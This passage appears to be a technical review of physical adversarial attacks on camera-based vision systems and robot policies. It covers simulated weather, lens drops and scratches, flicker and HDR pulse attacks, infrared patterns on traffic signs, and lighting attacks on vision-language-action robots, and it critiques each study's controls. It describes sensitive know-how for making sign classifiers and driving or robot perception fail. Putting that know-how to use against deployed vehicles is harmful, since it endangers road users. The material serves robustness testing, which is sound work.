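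Hu and colleagues did not test randomly drawn rain. The closest comparison is the first stage alone, which fooled Meta-CLIP on at most 12.7% of the photographs. But the second stage can make the rain denser and brighter as well as rearrange it, so heavy rain might cause many of the same errors without any search.

The photographs are also a problem, because the 30 categories include beds, toilets, pizzas and vases, so many of the pictures presumably show rain falling indoors. The results measure how CLIP handles bright streaks and uneven light laid over a photograph. A test of rain should start with outdoor scenes, but even on those, the attack draws streaks on the flat picture and doesn't account for rain hiding distant objects more than near ones.

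The team also gave the altered pictures to six larger models without a new search, and GPT-4o graded the output:

| Model | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 → 56.1 | 68 → 38 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 → 46.6 | 64 → 37 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 → 46.1 | 45 → 14 |
| BLIP-2 with a ViT-L encoder | 75.1 → 51.8 | 63 → 30 |
| BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP | 75.0 → 45.3 | 54 → 22 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 → 42.9 | 68 → 38 |

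The caption scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4o gave up to 10 points each for accuracy, consistency with human captions and a confident tone. A correct caption that contains the word "maybe" would lose points. If the team rescaled the total of 30 to 100, as the figures suggest, a confident caption about entirely the wrong object would still score about 33, only about 10 points below InstructBLIP's 42.9. The question scores don't have this problem, because GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong.

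### Fog over aerial photographs

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attacked eight classifiers that sort aerial photographs into classes such as "harbor" and "golf course". The attack, FogFool, generates a cloudy pattern with Perlin noise, a technique from computer graphics, and blends it with the photograph in a mix of 60% fog and 40% photograph. It then takes 20 gradient steps to adjust the fog's brightness at each pixel, smoothing the pattern slightly after each step.

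All of the ground is about equally far from a camera directly above it, so this blend matches the fog equation with t fixed at 0.4. Real patchy fog varies in density, and the ground shows more clearly through the thin patches. FogFool varies only the brightness of the fog, so its "thin" patches are darker but no more transparent.

Before the search, most of the classifiers kept more than 90% of their normal accuracy in fog of this density. After the search, the attack succeeded on an average of 96.79% of images in one dataset and 99.96% in the other, counting only images that the classifier had labelled correctly without fog.

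FogFool looks more like a pixel attack hidden in fog than a search for fog shapes that make a classifier fail. Each of its 20 steps changes the fog pattern by at most 1 level out of 255, and blending roughly halves the change, so all the steps together can shift a pixel in the final picture by only about 10 levels. That is close to the limit of 8 levels common in ordinary pixel attacks. The smoothing barely reaches beyond neighbouring pixels, so it leaves fine patterns in place.

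FogFool transferred well to other models. Zhuang and colleagues computed fog against three of the classifiers and tested it on the other five, where it succeeded on 51.58% of images in the first dataset and 83.74% in the second. It outperformed seven established transfer attacks, but those attacks added no fog, which gave FogFool an advantage. Testing the five classifiers on the fog as it was before the search would show how large that advantage was.

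### Snow on traffic signs

Snow that sticks to a sign changes the sign's surface rather than the air. In *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2025) used three image generators to make nine patches of snow, which they pasted onto five Street View photographs, each showing a different sign. For each patch, their program tried many positions and rotations and kept the combination that produced the highest confidence in a wrong label from the classifier, LISA-CNN.

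The attack succeeded in 43 of the 45 combinations, and both failures involved the yield sign. Each of the nine patches made the classifier label the pedestrian crossing sign "stop ahead", with 82% to 94% confidence, and the merge sign "pedestrian crossing", with more than 96% confidence. Since patches with different textures produced the same mistakes, the texture of the snow probably matters less than which part of the symbol it covers.

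A patch that hides much of the symbol might cause an error wherever it lands. Testing random positions would show whether the search mattered, and the share that cause errors would also be a better guide to the danger from natural snowfall. The result of 43 out of 45 comes from one photograph per sign, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on other stop or merge signs.

### Drops on the lens

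*AdvRain* (2023), by Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, simulates raindrops on the camera instead of in the scene. It builds each drop from a circle and an oval, then blurs and distorts the part of the picture behind it. To place the drops, the attack first uses Grad-CAM to find the regions on which a classifier's answer depends. It then tries random positions within those regions and keeps the most harmful ones. The same pattern of drops has to work for all images of a class, such as every picture of a parrot.

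The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers on images they had labelled correctly without drops. Each drop had a radius of 10 pixels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so 40 drops covered at most a quarter of the image.

| Drops | VGG-19, ImageNet | ResNet-34, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 81% |
| 20 | 59% | 69% |
| 30 | 46% | 50% |
| 40 | 39% | 43% |

The losses at 20 drops are 41 and 31 points, smaller than the "more than 45% and 40%" in the paper's abstract. Larger drops do more harm. With a radius of 15 pixels, 20 drops reduced VGG-19's accuracy to 37%. The attack's measured strength also depends heavily on which classes are tested. With 40 drops, VGG-19 still recognised 60% of the parrots but only 4% of the Walker hounds. Guesmi and colleagues attribute the difference to the 120 dog breeds among ImageNet's classes.

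The team placed drops at random to imitate natural rain. One random layout lowered accuracy by 3 points, another unoptimised layout lowered it by about 23, and the layout found by the search lowered it by 60. The search clearly helped, but the gap between the two unoptimised layouts shows how much the effect depends on chance. A control should therefore use hundreds of random layouts and report the spread as well as the average.

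### "Distracting Downpour" and particles in three dimensions

Most early weather attacks drew rain or snow on a single flat image. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) lists eight, including Zhai and colleagues' rain attack on object detectors, which they paired with rain removal as a defence, and an attack that used fog to mislead a steering model. Only AdvHaze, a 2021 haze attack on classifiers, accounted for distance, which the fog equation requires.

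Schmalfuss and colleagues wanted to attack models that estimate optical flow, meaning how far each point in a video moves between two frames. Simulated weather without depth would be a poor test for these models, because a snowflake that crosses the picture at the wrong speed for its distance could confuse them for reasons unrelated to snow.

The team therefore placed 3,000 particles in the three-dimensional scene. Each one looks smaller with distance, disappears behind nearer objects and leaves a streak that depends on its own movement and the camera's. The program needs the scene's depth and the camera's position, so the main tests used Sintel, an animated film that comes with both. The search uses the model's gradients to shift each particle's position, colour and transparency, with a penalty for large shifts. It aims to make the model detect no motion anywhere in the scene.

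The table shows how much the estimated motion changed, in pixels, when the team added particles at random and after the search adjusted them.

| Model | Random particles | Searched particles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 10.23 | 14.23 | 1.4 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.68 | 16.01 | 1.5 |
| SpyNet | 4.42 | 7.78 | 1.8 |
| RAFT | 3.80 | 8.32 | 2.2 |
| GMA | 3.77 | 9.50 | 2.5 |
| FlowFormer | 2.56 | 5.71 | 2.2 |

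In this comparison, which the 2026 rain attack lacked, random particles alone caused 40% to 72% of the change. The particles were plain grey dots without motion blur. With more realistic snow, the searched version changed the estimates by 7 to 21 pixels.

Fog is an exception. The searched fog changed the estimates by only 0.7 to 3.4 pixels, while random fog changed them by 3.2 to 5.9 pixels in an earlier test. This gives no reason to think that the search helped the attack, but it does not prove that the search made the fog less harmful, because the two tests used different sets of frames.

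The models also ranked differently in snow than under pixel attacks, so a model's resistance to pixel attacks does not predict how well it will do in snow. FlowFormer's output changed the most under the strongest pixel attack, by 14.68 pixels, but the least under adversarial snow, by 7.10. FlowNet2's changed by 11.77 pixels under the pixel attack and 16.83 under snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues think the more accurate models recognise each flake as a small moving object, while the others spread its motion over the surrounding area.

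Adding random snow to half of one set of RAFT's training frames reduced the change in its output under searched snow from 9.93 to 3.76 pixels, and slightly improved its accuracy on clean frames. The change under random fog stayed almost the same (3.54 against 3.52 pixels), so a model trained on one kind of weather still needs testing on the others.

### Generated weather and real bad weather

Image generators can also help find scenes in which object detection fails. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses a diffusion model to produce driving scenes containing a white car, a truck or a drone. Text prompts specify fog, rain, snow, dust storms or glaring sun, and an adversarial signal steers the generator towards scenes that cause these failures.

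Such scenes can look more natural than drawn streaks, but, as with IC-Light's relit photographs, the generator may also distort the outline of the truck, and a missed detection may then have nothing to do with the weather. Developers who generate bad weather for training data already face this problem. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) recommends a filter to remove "hallucinated" pictures. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, blend each generated picture with its original to suppress invented details. The risk is greater when the generator is also searching for failures, because distorting objects is an easy way to cause them.

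Developers accept these problems because real footage is scarce. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *AutoAWG* system generates bad weather for driving videos, call the lack of real video the main obstacle to reliable perception in such conditions. One real collection, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC), is an important check on simulated weather, and Shapiro and colleagues tested their models on it. In the Instruct Pix2Pix study, training on generated weather reduced the loss of accuracy in a driving simulator, but YOLO detectors did not benefit as much on real photographs.

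Average accuracy on a dataset like ACDC estimates how often a model will fail in ordinary bad weather, provided the photographs resemble the weather where the model will be used. It can easily miss a rare failure. A search can find one, but doesn't measure how often it would occur in nature.

How much a rare failure matters depends on how long it lasts. Suppose one in a thousand arrangements of snowflakes makes a detector miss a pedestrian. At 30 frames per second, with a new arrangement in every frame, the detector would fail about every 33 seconds. Each failure would last a single frame, so a system that combines several frames would probably recover. If one in a thousand arrangements of drops on the lens has the same effect, failures are rarer, but each may last until the drops move. A tester can estimate both rates by sampling weather at random, counting the failures and measuring how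 many frames in a row they last. The search then shows how much worse the weather could get.

### Whether anyone could arrange the weather

None of the attacks with reported results included a physical test. They also differ in whether anyone could carry them out:

| Attack | Simulated weather | Could someone arrange it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Rain in the air, with pools of light | No, apart from the light |
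| Zhuang and colleagues | Fog between an aerial camera and the ground | No |
| Schmalfuss and colleagues | Snow, rain and fog in the air | No |
| Etim and Szefer | Snow stuck to a sign | Yes, by hand |
| Guesmi and colleagues | Drops on the lens | Possibly, with a sticker |

Schmalfuss and colleagues say that nobody can manipulate real weather, and present their attack as a way to measure worst-case performance. Zhuang and colleagues call FogFool a practical threat, but nobody can set the brightness of real fog pixel by pixel. An attacker who can edit the stored image could add the fog digitally, but could just as well use an ordinary pixel attack.

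Guesmi and colleagues propose printing their drops on a translucent sticker and placing it over the lens. They warn that the result would depend on the camera and on exact placement. A sticker on the lens is also too close to be in focus, so the printed drops would look softer and larger than the simulated ones, as with the scratches in the lens-damage study mentioned earlier. An attacker who can reach the camera also has simpler options, such as covering it.

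Published lists of physical attacks can hide these differences. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists AdvRain, fakeWeather, Adversarial Rain and AdvRD as physical attacks that use stickers. But according to Guesmi and colleagues, fakeWeather needs access to the computer's hardware or image memory. "Physical" in such a list may describe how an attack is meant to reach the camera, so a tester should check whether anyone photographed the result.

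## Testing with pulsed, infrared and scattered light at the camera

A camera can record a scene differently from how a person standing next to it sees it. Many sensors expose their rows at slightly different moments, and many cameras merge several exposures into one image. Some cameras also respond to infrared light, and every camera sits behind glass that can scatter light across the image. Unlike the visible laser beams described earlier, an attack that exploits one of these properties may produce a pattern that exists only in the recorded image.

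### Stripes from a rolling shutter

In a rolling-shutter camera, each row of the sensor starts its exposure slightly after the row above it. If a lamp flickers while the camera captures an image, some rows collect more of its light than others, and the image shows bright and dark stripes. People see a steady lamp if the flicker is fast enough.

Suppose a sensor has 1,000 rows and takes 20 milliseconds to start exposing them all, while a lamp flickers 500 times a second. The lamp completes ten cycles in those 20 milliseconds, so one bright and one dark stripe together cover 100 rows. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, a row can fall entirely within a bright or a dark phase, and the stripes are strong, but at 20 milliseconds every row collects ten full cycles and the stripes disappear. Cameras lengthen their exposure in dim light, so darkness can weaken this attack, while strong daylight overwhelms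 the lamp's light. A test report therefore needs to include the exposure time as well as the lux readings.

*Invisible Perturbations* (2021), by Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, used the rolling shutter to create adversarial examples. In *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026), Domeke, Kühr and colleagues list later versions that erased objects or imitated traffic-light signals. They note that such attacks require measuring the target camera beforehand, so a result from one camera is weak evidence about another. A suitable control is a steady lamp of the same average brightness. A global-shutter camera exposes all its rows at once, so a flickering lamp produces no stripes, but it can still change the brightness from one frame to the next.

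### Pulsed light and merged exposures

To show detail in both bright and dark areas, many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. The exposures might last 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The merging software assumes that the light stays constant, so that the longest exposure collects about 60 times as much light as the shortest. A brief pulse of light can break this assumption by falling within one exposure and missing another. Domeke and colleagues exploit this in an attack they call FLASH.

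Seven cameras recorded a scene in a dark room, with the light source 2 m away. Each recorded it without added light, under steady light of the same measured strength as FLASH, under flashes at random frequencies, and under FLASH. The table gives the share of FLASH frames that were at least 50% darker than the recordings under steady light or random flashes.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
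|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 25.1% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (no HDR) | 27.0% | 30.3% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages should be read with care because the comparison recordings are much brighter than the room without added light. In Domeke and colleagues' example for the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 without added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under FLASH. Even the unlit recording was therefore 84% darker than the one under steady light. The drop from 11.2 to 9.0 is smaller but more informative, because dazzle alone would not make a picture darker than it was without the lamp. The software may have discarded an overexposed long exposure and kept the short ones, which are almost black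 at night. Nobody could check this because commercial cameras don't give access to the separate exposures.

The Wyze camera also switched on its automatic spotlight or infrared mode, which it uses in low visibility, in all 10 trials with FLASH, but in none of the 10 with steady light or the 10 with random flashes. This is the clearest evidence that the timing of the pulses mattered. Domeke and colleagues don't report how often the camera did this in the unlit room, so the pulses may have made the scene look dark to the camera or may only have failed to make it look brighter.

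It is less certain that merging exposures causes the darkening. The Raspberry Pi HQ camera was not merging exposures, yet its frames darkened more often than those of most of the HDR cameras. Only 1.0% and 6.3% of its frames darkened by 80% or more, compared with 50.0% and 24.9% for the iPhone, so HDR may make the worst failures more common. But the cameras differ in many other ways, so running the same camera with HDR on and off would be a better test.

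Distance and ambient light both weaken the attack. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 61 levels at 2 m to 13 at 8 m. With the source at 2 m, it fell from 60 levels in darkness to 6 at 27 lux, about the light of a dim room. In a simulation of daytime conditions, the change stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings.

The team also tested a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot. The display normally showed a red blocked path when a target such as a traffic cone was ahead, but it showed no path under FLASH. The cone's part of the image lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, but a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. The light source stood 3 m directly in front of the camera, and the only control was the same scene with the source off, so ordinary dazzle could explain the missing path. The recordings also contain a dark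 horizontal band, which a rolling shutter would produce.

### Emergency lights and accidental flicker

Flashing light can cause failures without an attacker. Engineers already knew that ordinary LED flicker can disturb HDR capture. *PaniCar* (2025) found that the flashing lights of emergency vehicles can lower an object detector's confidence below the level needed to report a vehicle.

These failures may last longer than the single-frame errors caused by falling snow. If a light flashes twice a second and stays on for half of each cycle, a camera running at 30 frames per second records seven or eight lit frames in a row. A tester should film the same vehicle with its lights off, on steadily and flashing, then report the longest run of missed frames as well as the average.

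### Infrared patterns on traffic signs

People can't see light with wavelengths above about 760 nanometres, but ordinary camera sensors respond to near-infrared light up to about 1,000 nanometres. Many cameras have a filter that blocks this light. Carmakers often leave the filter out because it makes cameras less useful in low light, according to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025). Without the filter, near-infrared light shows up in the image as red, purple or magenta.

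The team, who presented the work at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, shone an infrared lamp at a sign through a printed film. The film blocks the light in small squares, and a random search chooses where the squares go. The program estimates the effect of the lamp on each colour channel c as follows:

new value = old value + ρ(c) × old red value

The factor ρ is largest for the red channel and shrinks as the ambient light gets stronger. The formula uses the sign's red value in place of its infrared reflectance, which an ordinary photograph does not record. This approximation seems reasonable for these signs. The search succeeded on every photograph taken under real infrared light and on 88% to 94% of the simulated ones, so the simulation slightly underestimates the attack.

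Unlike the shadow attack, this attack lets the attacker choose which wrong label to aim for. The table gives digital success rates on GTSRB for changing a speed limit to the lowest one, changing a stop sign to a speed limit, and causing any error.

| Ambient light | Speed limit to lowest | Stop to speed limit | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96% | 76% | 95% |
| 1,000 lux | 96% | 73% | 95% |
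| 2,000 lux | 92% | 69% | 94% |
| 3,000 lux | 81% | 57% | 89% |
| 4,000 lux | 41% | 15% | 68% |

Randomly placed squares fooled the classifier about half as often as squares placed by search, which succeeded in 90.6% of cases on average in a separate untargeted test at 10 lux. The search therefore makes the attack more effective, but infrared light with any pattern of hard edges causes many errors even without it. In the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues confirmed that the classifier still read the signs correctly under a plain infrared spot.

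They tested ten printed patterns for each goal at about 1,000 lux, with the lamp 2 m from the sign. Against the classifier, every pattern worked indoors, and 80% to 100% worked outdoors. When they drove past at up to 30 km/h, the attacks succeeded in 80% to 99% of frames. Although they describe conditions like these as bright, 1,000 lux is about one eighteenth of the sunny-day level that Lovisotto and colleagues give. A weaker lamp worked only up to 300 lux.

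### A spinning infrared display

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put a display made of spinning infrared lights in front of the sign. If the camera's exposure lasts at least one full turn, the lights blur into a complete disc. Exposures in bright daylight are too short for this, so the attack works only at night, at dusk or indoors.

The team tested 12 models, each on a 30-second video from each distance. The table gives the share of frames in which a 30 cm disc made the model misread a stop sign. The datasets used to train the models are in brackets.

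| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (GTSRB) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small (GTSRB) | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (GTSRB) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNeXt-101 (GTSRB) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-32 (GTSRB) | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 (GTSRB) | 0% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base (GTSRB) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
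| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 8% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base (ImageNet) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO11 (COCO) | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN (COCO) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models made few or no mistakes when the display was spinning with its lights off, except for the ImageNet version of ResNet-50 at 15 and 20 m. Its 100% scores at those distances are therefore not evidence that the light caused the errors.

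Eight of the 12 models read the sign correctly in every frame at 5 m. A car at 30 km/h covers that distance in 0.6 seconds, so a correct reading may come too late. The results also vary between signs. The GTSRB version of ResNet-50 misread the stop sign in every frame at 5 m but misread a 30 km/h sign in only 3% of frames.

The most common wrong label for the two main models was "no vehicles", a German sign with a white centre inside a red ring. A glowing disc on a red stop sign looks much like that to the camera, so the label may be reasonable given the image. Kühr and colleagues also built a version with visible light. Blue, cyan and magenta discs fooled the model in every frame at every distance, which suggests that infrared mainly serves to hide the attack.

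Position mattered most at close range. When the team moved the disc away from the recommended spot, it caused errors in at most 5% of frames at 5 and 10 m. At 20 m, the error rate ranged from 24% to 100%, depending on the model and the pattern.

Seven models misread between 23% and 98% of frames in a driving test at up to 10 km/h with a 15 cm display on a speed limit sign. The team did not test whether passers-by would notice the display's spinning blades.

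### Scratches that turn headlights into streaks

A scratch on a lens or its protective cover scatters light from a bright source, such as a headlight, into a long streak. The scratch, like water on the lens, stays in place from frame to frame, but it has little effect until a suitable light appears. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* describes SLASH, an attack that uses these streaks to cause errors in models that estimate distance.

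Each scratch has two parameters, its angle and its offset from the centre of the cover, so a CMA-ES search has to choose only four numbers for two scratches. The program projects each scratch onto the image as a line and centres the streak at the point on that line nearest to the headlight. As the other car moves, the streak slides along the line. The attacker can't choose the streak's length, because it depends mainly on how far out of focus the scratch is.

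The researchers tested the attack digitally on scenes from the driving dataset nuScenes. The table shows how much the attack shifted the estimated distance to a vehicle, as a percentage of the true distance. The last two columns are for scratches designed to make the vehicle seem closer or farther away.

| Model | Time | Random scratches, mean | Closer | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | Day | −3.0% | −20.3% | +14.3% |
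| MonoDepth2 | Night | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | Day | −1.1% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| md4all | Night | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.6% | −9.3% | +5.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Night | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

The random-scratch column may understate the effect of ordinary damage. It appears to average positive and negative shifts, so a scratch that makes a car seem 20% closer would cancel one that makes it seem 20% farther away. The average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, would be more useful for testing worn lenses.

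A scratch also has to work on cars the attacker has never seen. On new scenes with vehicles at similar distances and angles, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect. Models that detect objects in three dimensions were harder to mislead, with shifts of at most 8.5%.

For the physical test, the researchers filmed an approaching car with two cameras mounted one above the other, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean cover. In the strongest daytime case, the car's estimated distance was 20 m through the clean cover and 26 m through the scratched one. With clean covers on both cameras, the estimates differed by about 1.5% or less by day and by 3.3% to 5.7% at night. With the scratched cover but the car's lights off at night, the average shift was +0.1% for one model and −1.6% for the other. These controls show that the effect depends on both the scratch and the light. The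 test did not include a randomly scratched cover, which would have shown how much the design of the scratch mattered.

The error also occurred in a commercial stereo camera, which has two lenses. When the team scratched one side, the camera reported a surface about 2 m away, but the real surface was 21 m away.

### What people would notice and which cameras are unaffected

| Source of the failure | What a person might notice | Cameras that avoid it |
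|---|---|---|
| Rolling-shutter stripes | A lamp that seems steady | Global-shutter cameras |
| FLASH | A bright lamp pointed at the camera | Probably those that capture all HDR exposures at once |
| Infrared pattern through film | A small box near the sign, but not its light | Cameras with an infrared filter |
| Spinning infrared display | Blades and a motor at the sign | Cameras with an infrared filter |
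| Scratched cover | A fine scratch, on close inspection | No known design |
| Emergency lights | The flashing lights | No known design |

The evidence is strongest for the infrared filter. Kühr and colleagues filmed their display with and without the filter, using the same sensor. Two classifiers misread every frame filmed without the filter and none filmed with it. Domeke and colleagues expect cameras that capture their HDR exposures simultaneously to resist FLASH, because there is no time gap between the exposures, but they did not test any such camera.

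Unlike the other attacks, SLASH requires access to the camera only once, and the attacker can then leave. The streak may be visible in the recording, but it looks like flare from a worn or dirty lens.

### Why ordinary image datasets miss these failures

A photograph in a dataset is the camera's processed output. It no longer contains the separate HDR exposures, and it doesn't record how the light changed while the sensor was reading its rows. If the camera had an infrared-blocking filter, the photograph doesn't record infrared light either. Changing the brightness of the stored pixels cannot restore this information, so a model can score well on every altered copy and still fail on images from a different camera.

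Testers can add some of the missing steps. Zimmer and colleagues photographed traffic signs with and without infrared light and published the images. Domeke and colleagues built HDR-Lab, an open-source program that lets a tester change one exposure before merging it with the others. The SLASH researchers drew streaks onto nuScenes images, but first had to mark the bright spots on each vehicle by hand. Each of these methods covers only the effect it was designed to include, so a tester still needs to film a real scene with the finished system's camera, using its normal exposure and HDR settings.

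## Testing robots that act on what they see

A perception model that controls a robot turns each camera image into a movement, and the movement determines what the camera sees next. Once the light has made the robot move differently, stored images no longer show what its camera would see, so a tester has to run the complete task for every candidate light.

Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If a task has five steps and the robot completes each one 95% of the time, it finishes 77% of its runs. If the light lowers the success rate of each step to 80%, it finishes 33%. But a robot can recover from an early mistake, and there are often several good ways to do a task. Testers therefore measure both whether the robot finished the task and how far it strayed from its usual path.

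In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how light disrupts a real task. They put a robot arm in a curtained box with eight programmable lamps and trained it under purple light to stack a red, a green and a blue cube. They ran it 20 times under each of four lights. The table gives the share of runs that got as far as each cube, and how far the arm misjudged the green cube's position when the gripper closed.

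| Light | Red | Green | Blue | Error at green cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80% | 70% | 70% | 13 mm |
| Half the blue | 80% | 40% | 40% | 22 mm |
| Right-hand lamps halved | 55% | 30% | 10% | 27 mm |
| All lamps halved | 50% | 25% | 20% | 19 mm |

In most failures, the gripper closed but didn't secure the cube, and the arm carried on stacking without it. Jin and colleagues warn that 20 runs per light are too few to rule out chance differences, such as in the cubes' starting positions.

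### Room lighting and indoor navigation

*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, published in November 2025, tests two navigation models, SPOC and FLaRe, in rendered homes. The researchers first ran SPOC on 200 object-finding episodes, at light intensities from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The success rate rose and fell irregularly, and the best and worst settings differed by nearly ten percentage points. The researchers concluded that even moderate changes in lighting can affect navigation.

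Chance could explain much of that curve. SPOC finds the object about half the time, and 21 success rates from 200 independent episodes each would typically span about 13 percentage points even if the light had no effect. Using the same 200 episodes at every intensity should reduce this noise, but measuring the reduction would require running one intensity several times. SPOC's results seem to vary between runs, as the published attack rates fit different numbers of successes in ordinary light, from 99 to 106 out of 200 (23.23% is 23 of 99, and 96.23% is 102 of 106).

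The static attack searches for one intensity per episode, using the brighter-or-darker loop from the first section. Its score adds up the agent's distance from the goal at every step, with later steps counting more because the agent has less time left to correct its course. The dynamic attack then switches the lamp on and off during the episode. At each step, it compares which way the agent would turn with the lamp on and off, and chooses the setting that would turn the agent further from the goal.

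The table gives the share of previously successful episodes that failed. In the "random switching" column, the lamp switched as often as in the dynamic attack, but at random moments.

| Model and task | Random intensity | Static attack | Random switching | Dynamic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23% | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| SPOC, fetch an object | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visit every room | 24% | 52% | 70% | 71% |
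| FLaRe, find an object | 12% | 47% | 48% | 53% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17% | 69% | 74% | 94% |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15% | 57% | 70% | 75% |

The static attack's advantage over random intensity is hard to interpret, because random intensity gets one attempt per episode, while the search runs the agent twice per round and stops at the first failure. An agent that fails one run in ten by chance will fail at least once in 20 runs 88% of the time, even if the light has no effect. The comparison lacks a control that runs the agent equally often under unchanged light. SPOC's 100% on the fetching task may also come from very few episodes. The rates of 75.00% and 87.50%, the second from a comparison attack on wall textures, are consistent with as few as eight successes in ordinary light.

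Random switching did nearly as well as the dynamic attack in four of the six rows, so frequent switching probably matters more than its timing. With one to three switches per episode, the attack on SPOC's object search succeeded 63% to 65% of the time, barely more than the static attack. The timed version must test both lights from the same position before each step, which is easy in a simulator but in real life would require a copy of the home and the agent.

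Episode length was an unreliable measure of harm, because an agent can fail quickly by stopping early in the wrong place. Under the dynamic attack, SPOC's object searches grew from 115 steps to 234, but FLaRe's room visits shrank from 196 steps to 188 even though three quarters of the previously successful visits now failed.

### Robot arms in simulation

Most lighting tests on robot arms use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They usually target vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

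In September 2025, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, applied the soft pools of light from their ITA attack to four VLAs, using one pool instead of three. CMA-ES tried 10 lights in each of 50 rounds, looking for a high value of this score:

score = −Σ cos(usual action, action under the light) + λ · (1 if the task fails)

The cosine is 1 when both actions point the same way, so the first term rewards lights that push the arm away from its usual movements. But an arm that moves differently may still complete its task, so the team set λ high enough that a failure counts for more than any change in movement.

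*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. It uses a fixed set of changes to the light's intensity, direction, colour and shadows, with no search. According to *DIVA* (2026), the set has 1,142 lighting variants, and a standard evaluation runs each variant once. The table compares average success rates in the two studies.

| Model | Ordinary light, Eva-VLA | Random pool | Searched pool | Ordinary light, LIBERO-Plus | Fixed set |
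|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 62% | 37% | 76.5% | 4.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 74% | 52% | 97.1% | 85.8% |
| UniVLA | 92.7% | 87.5% | 65.5% | 95.2% | 59.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 95% | 88% | not tested | not tested |

OpenVLA did far worse under the fixed lights than under the pool that the search had chosen to harm it. The range of lights in a test can therefore matter more than whether the test searches for the most harmful one. For example, the pool has no colour setting, so searching could not reveal a weakness to red light.

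π0.5 lost only 8 points to the searched light, compared with 82 when the search rotated the objects instead. Even those 8 points call for some caution, because in one group of tasks UniVLA failed less often under random light (5%) than in ordinary light (11%). Liu and colleagues also retrained π0.5 on the harmful scenes they had found, which lowered its failure rate under searched light from 12.3% to 6.3% and raised it from 4% to 5% in ordinary light. On a real arm, they show a task failing under extreme lighting and describe jerky, oscillating movements.

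Fei and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models to a camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes less with the lighting. OpenVLA has only a fixed external camera. OpenVLA-OFT, which has both cameras, lost 11 points under the fixed lights, while a version without the wrist camera lost 27. When the team replaced the external view with black frames, three models with wrist cameras still completed 43% to 67% of the tasks.

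Some newer models succeed at nearly all of this lighting test. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3% success, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 94.92%, or 1,084 of the 1,142 variants, for a model without extra training on the changes. Others score lower, such as the model in *ΔWAM* (2026), at 86.8%. These scores don't measure how well the models would perform under a light chosen to make them fail.

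### The FLARE spotlight

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, published in July 2026, presents an attack called FLARE (unrelated to the navigation model with a similar name). The attack searches over the colour and other settings of a single spotlight aimed at the centre of the robot's workspace. The chosen light stays the same for every episode and every task in the group, so an attacker would only have to set up one lamp.

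For each run, FLARE compares the position of the robot's gripper with its position at the same moment in ordinary light:

score = average distance + 2 × final distance + 5 × (1 if the task fails)

Bayesian optimisation tries 300 lights, the first 50 of them at random. Each trial uses five of a group's ten tasks, and the next trial uses the other five. A search takes 4 to 14 hours on one graphics processor.

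The main target was SmolVLA, a small VLA. The researchers tested one version trained normally and another trained on images with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Each success rate under random or optimised light comes from 500 episodes. The last column gives the success rate when the model received grey images in ordinary light.

| Tasks | Training | Ordinary light | Random light | Optimised light | Grey images |
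|---|---|---|---|---|---|
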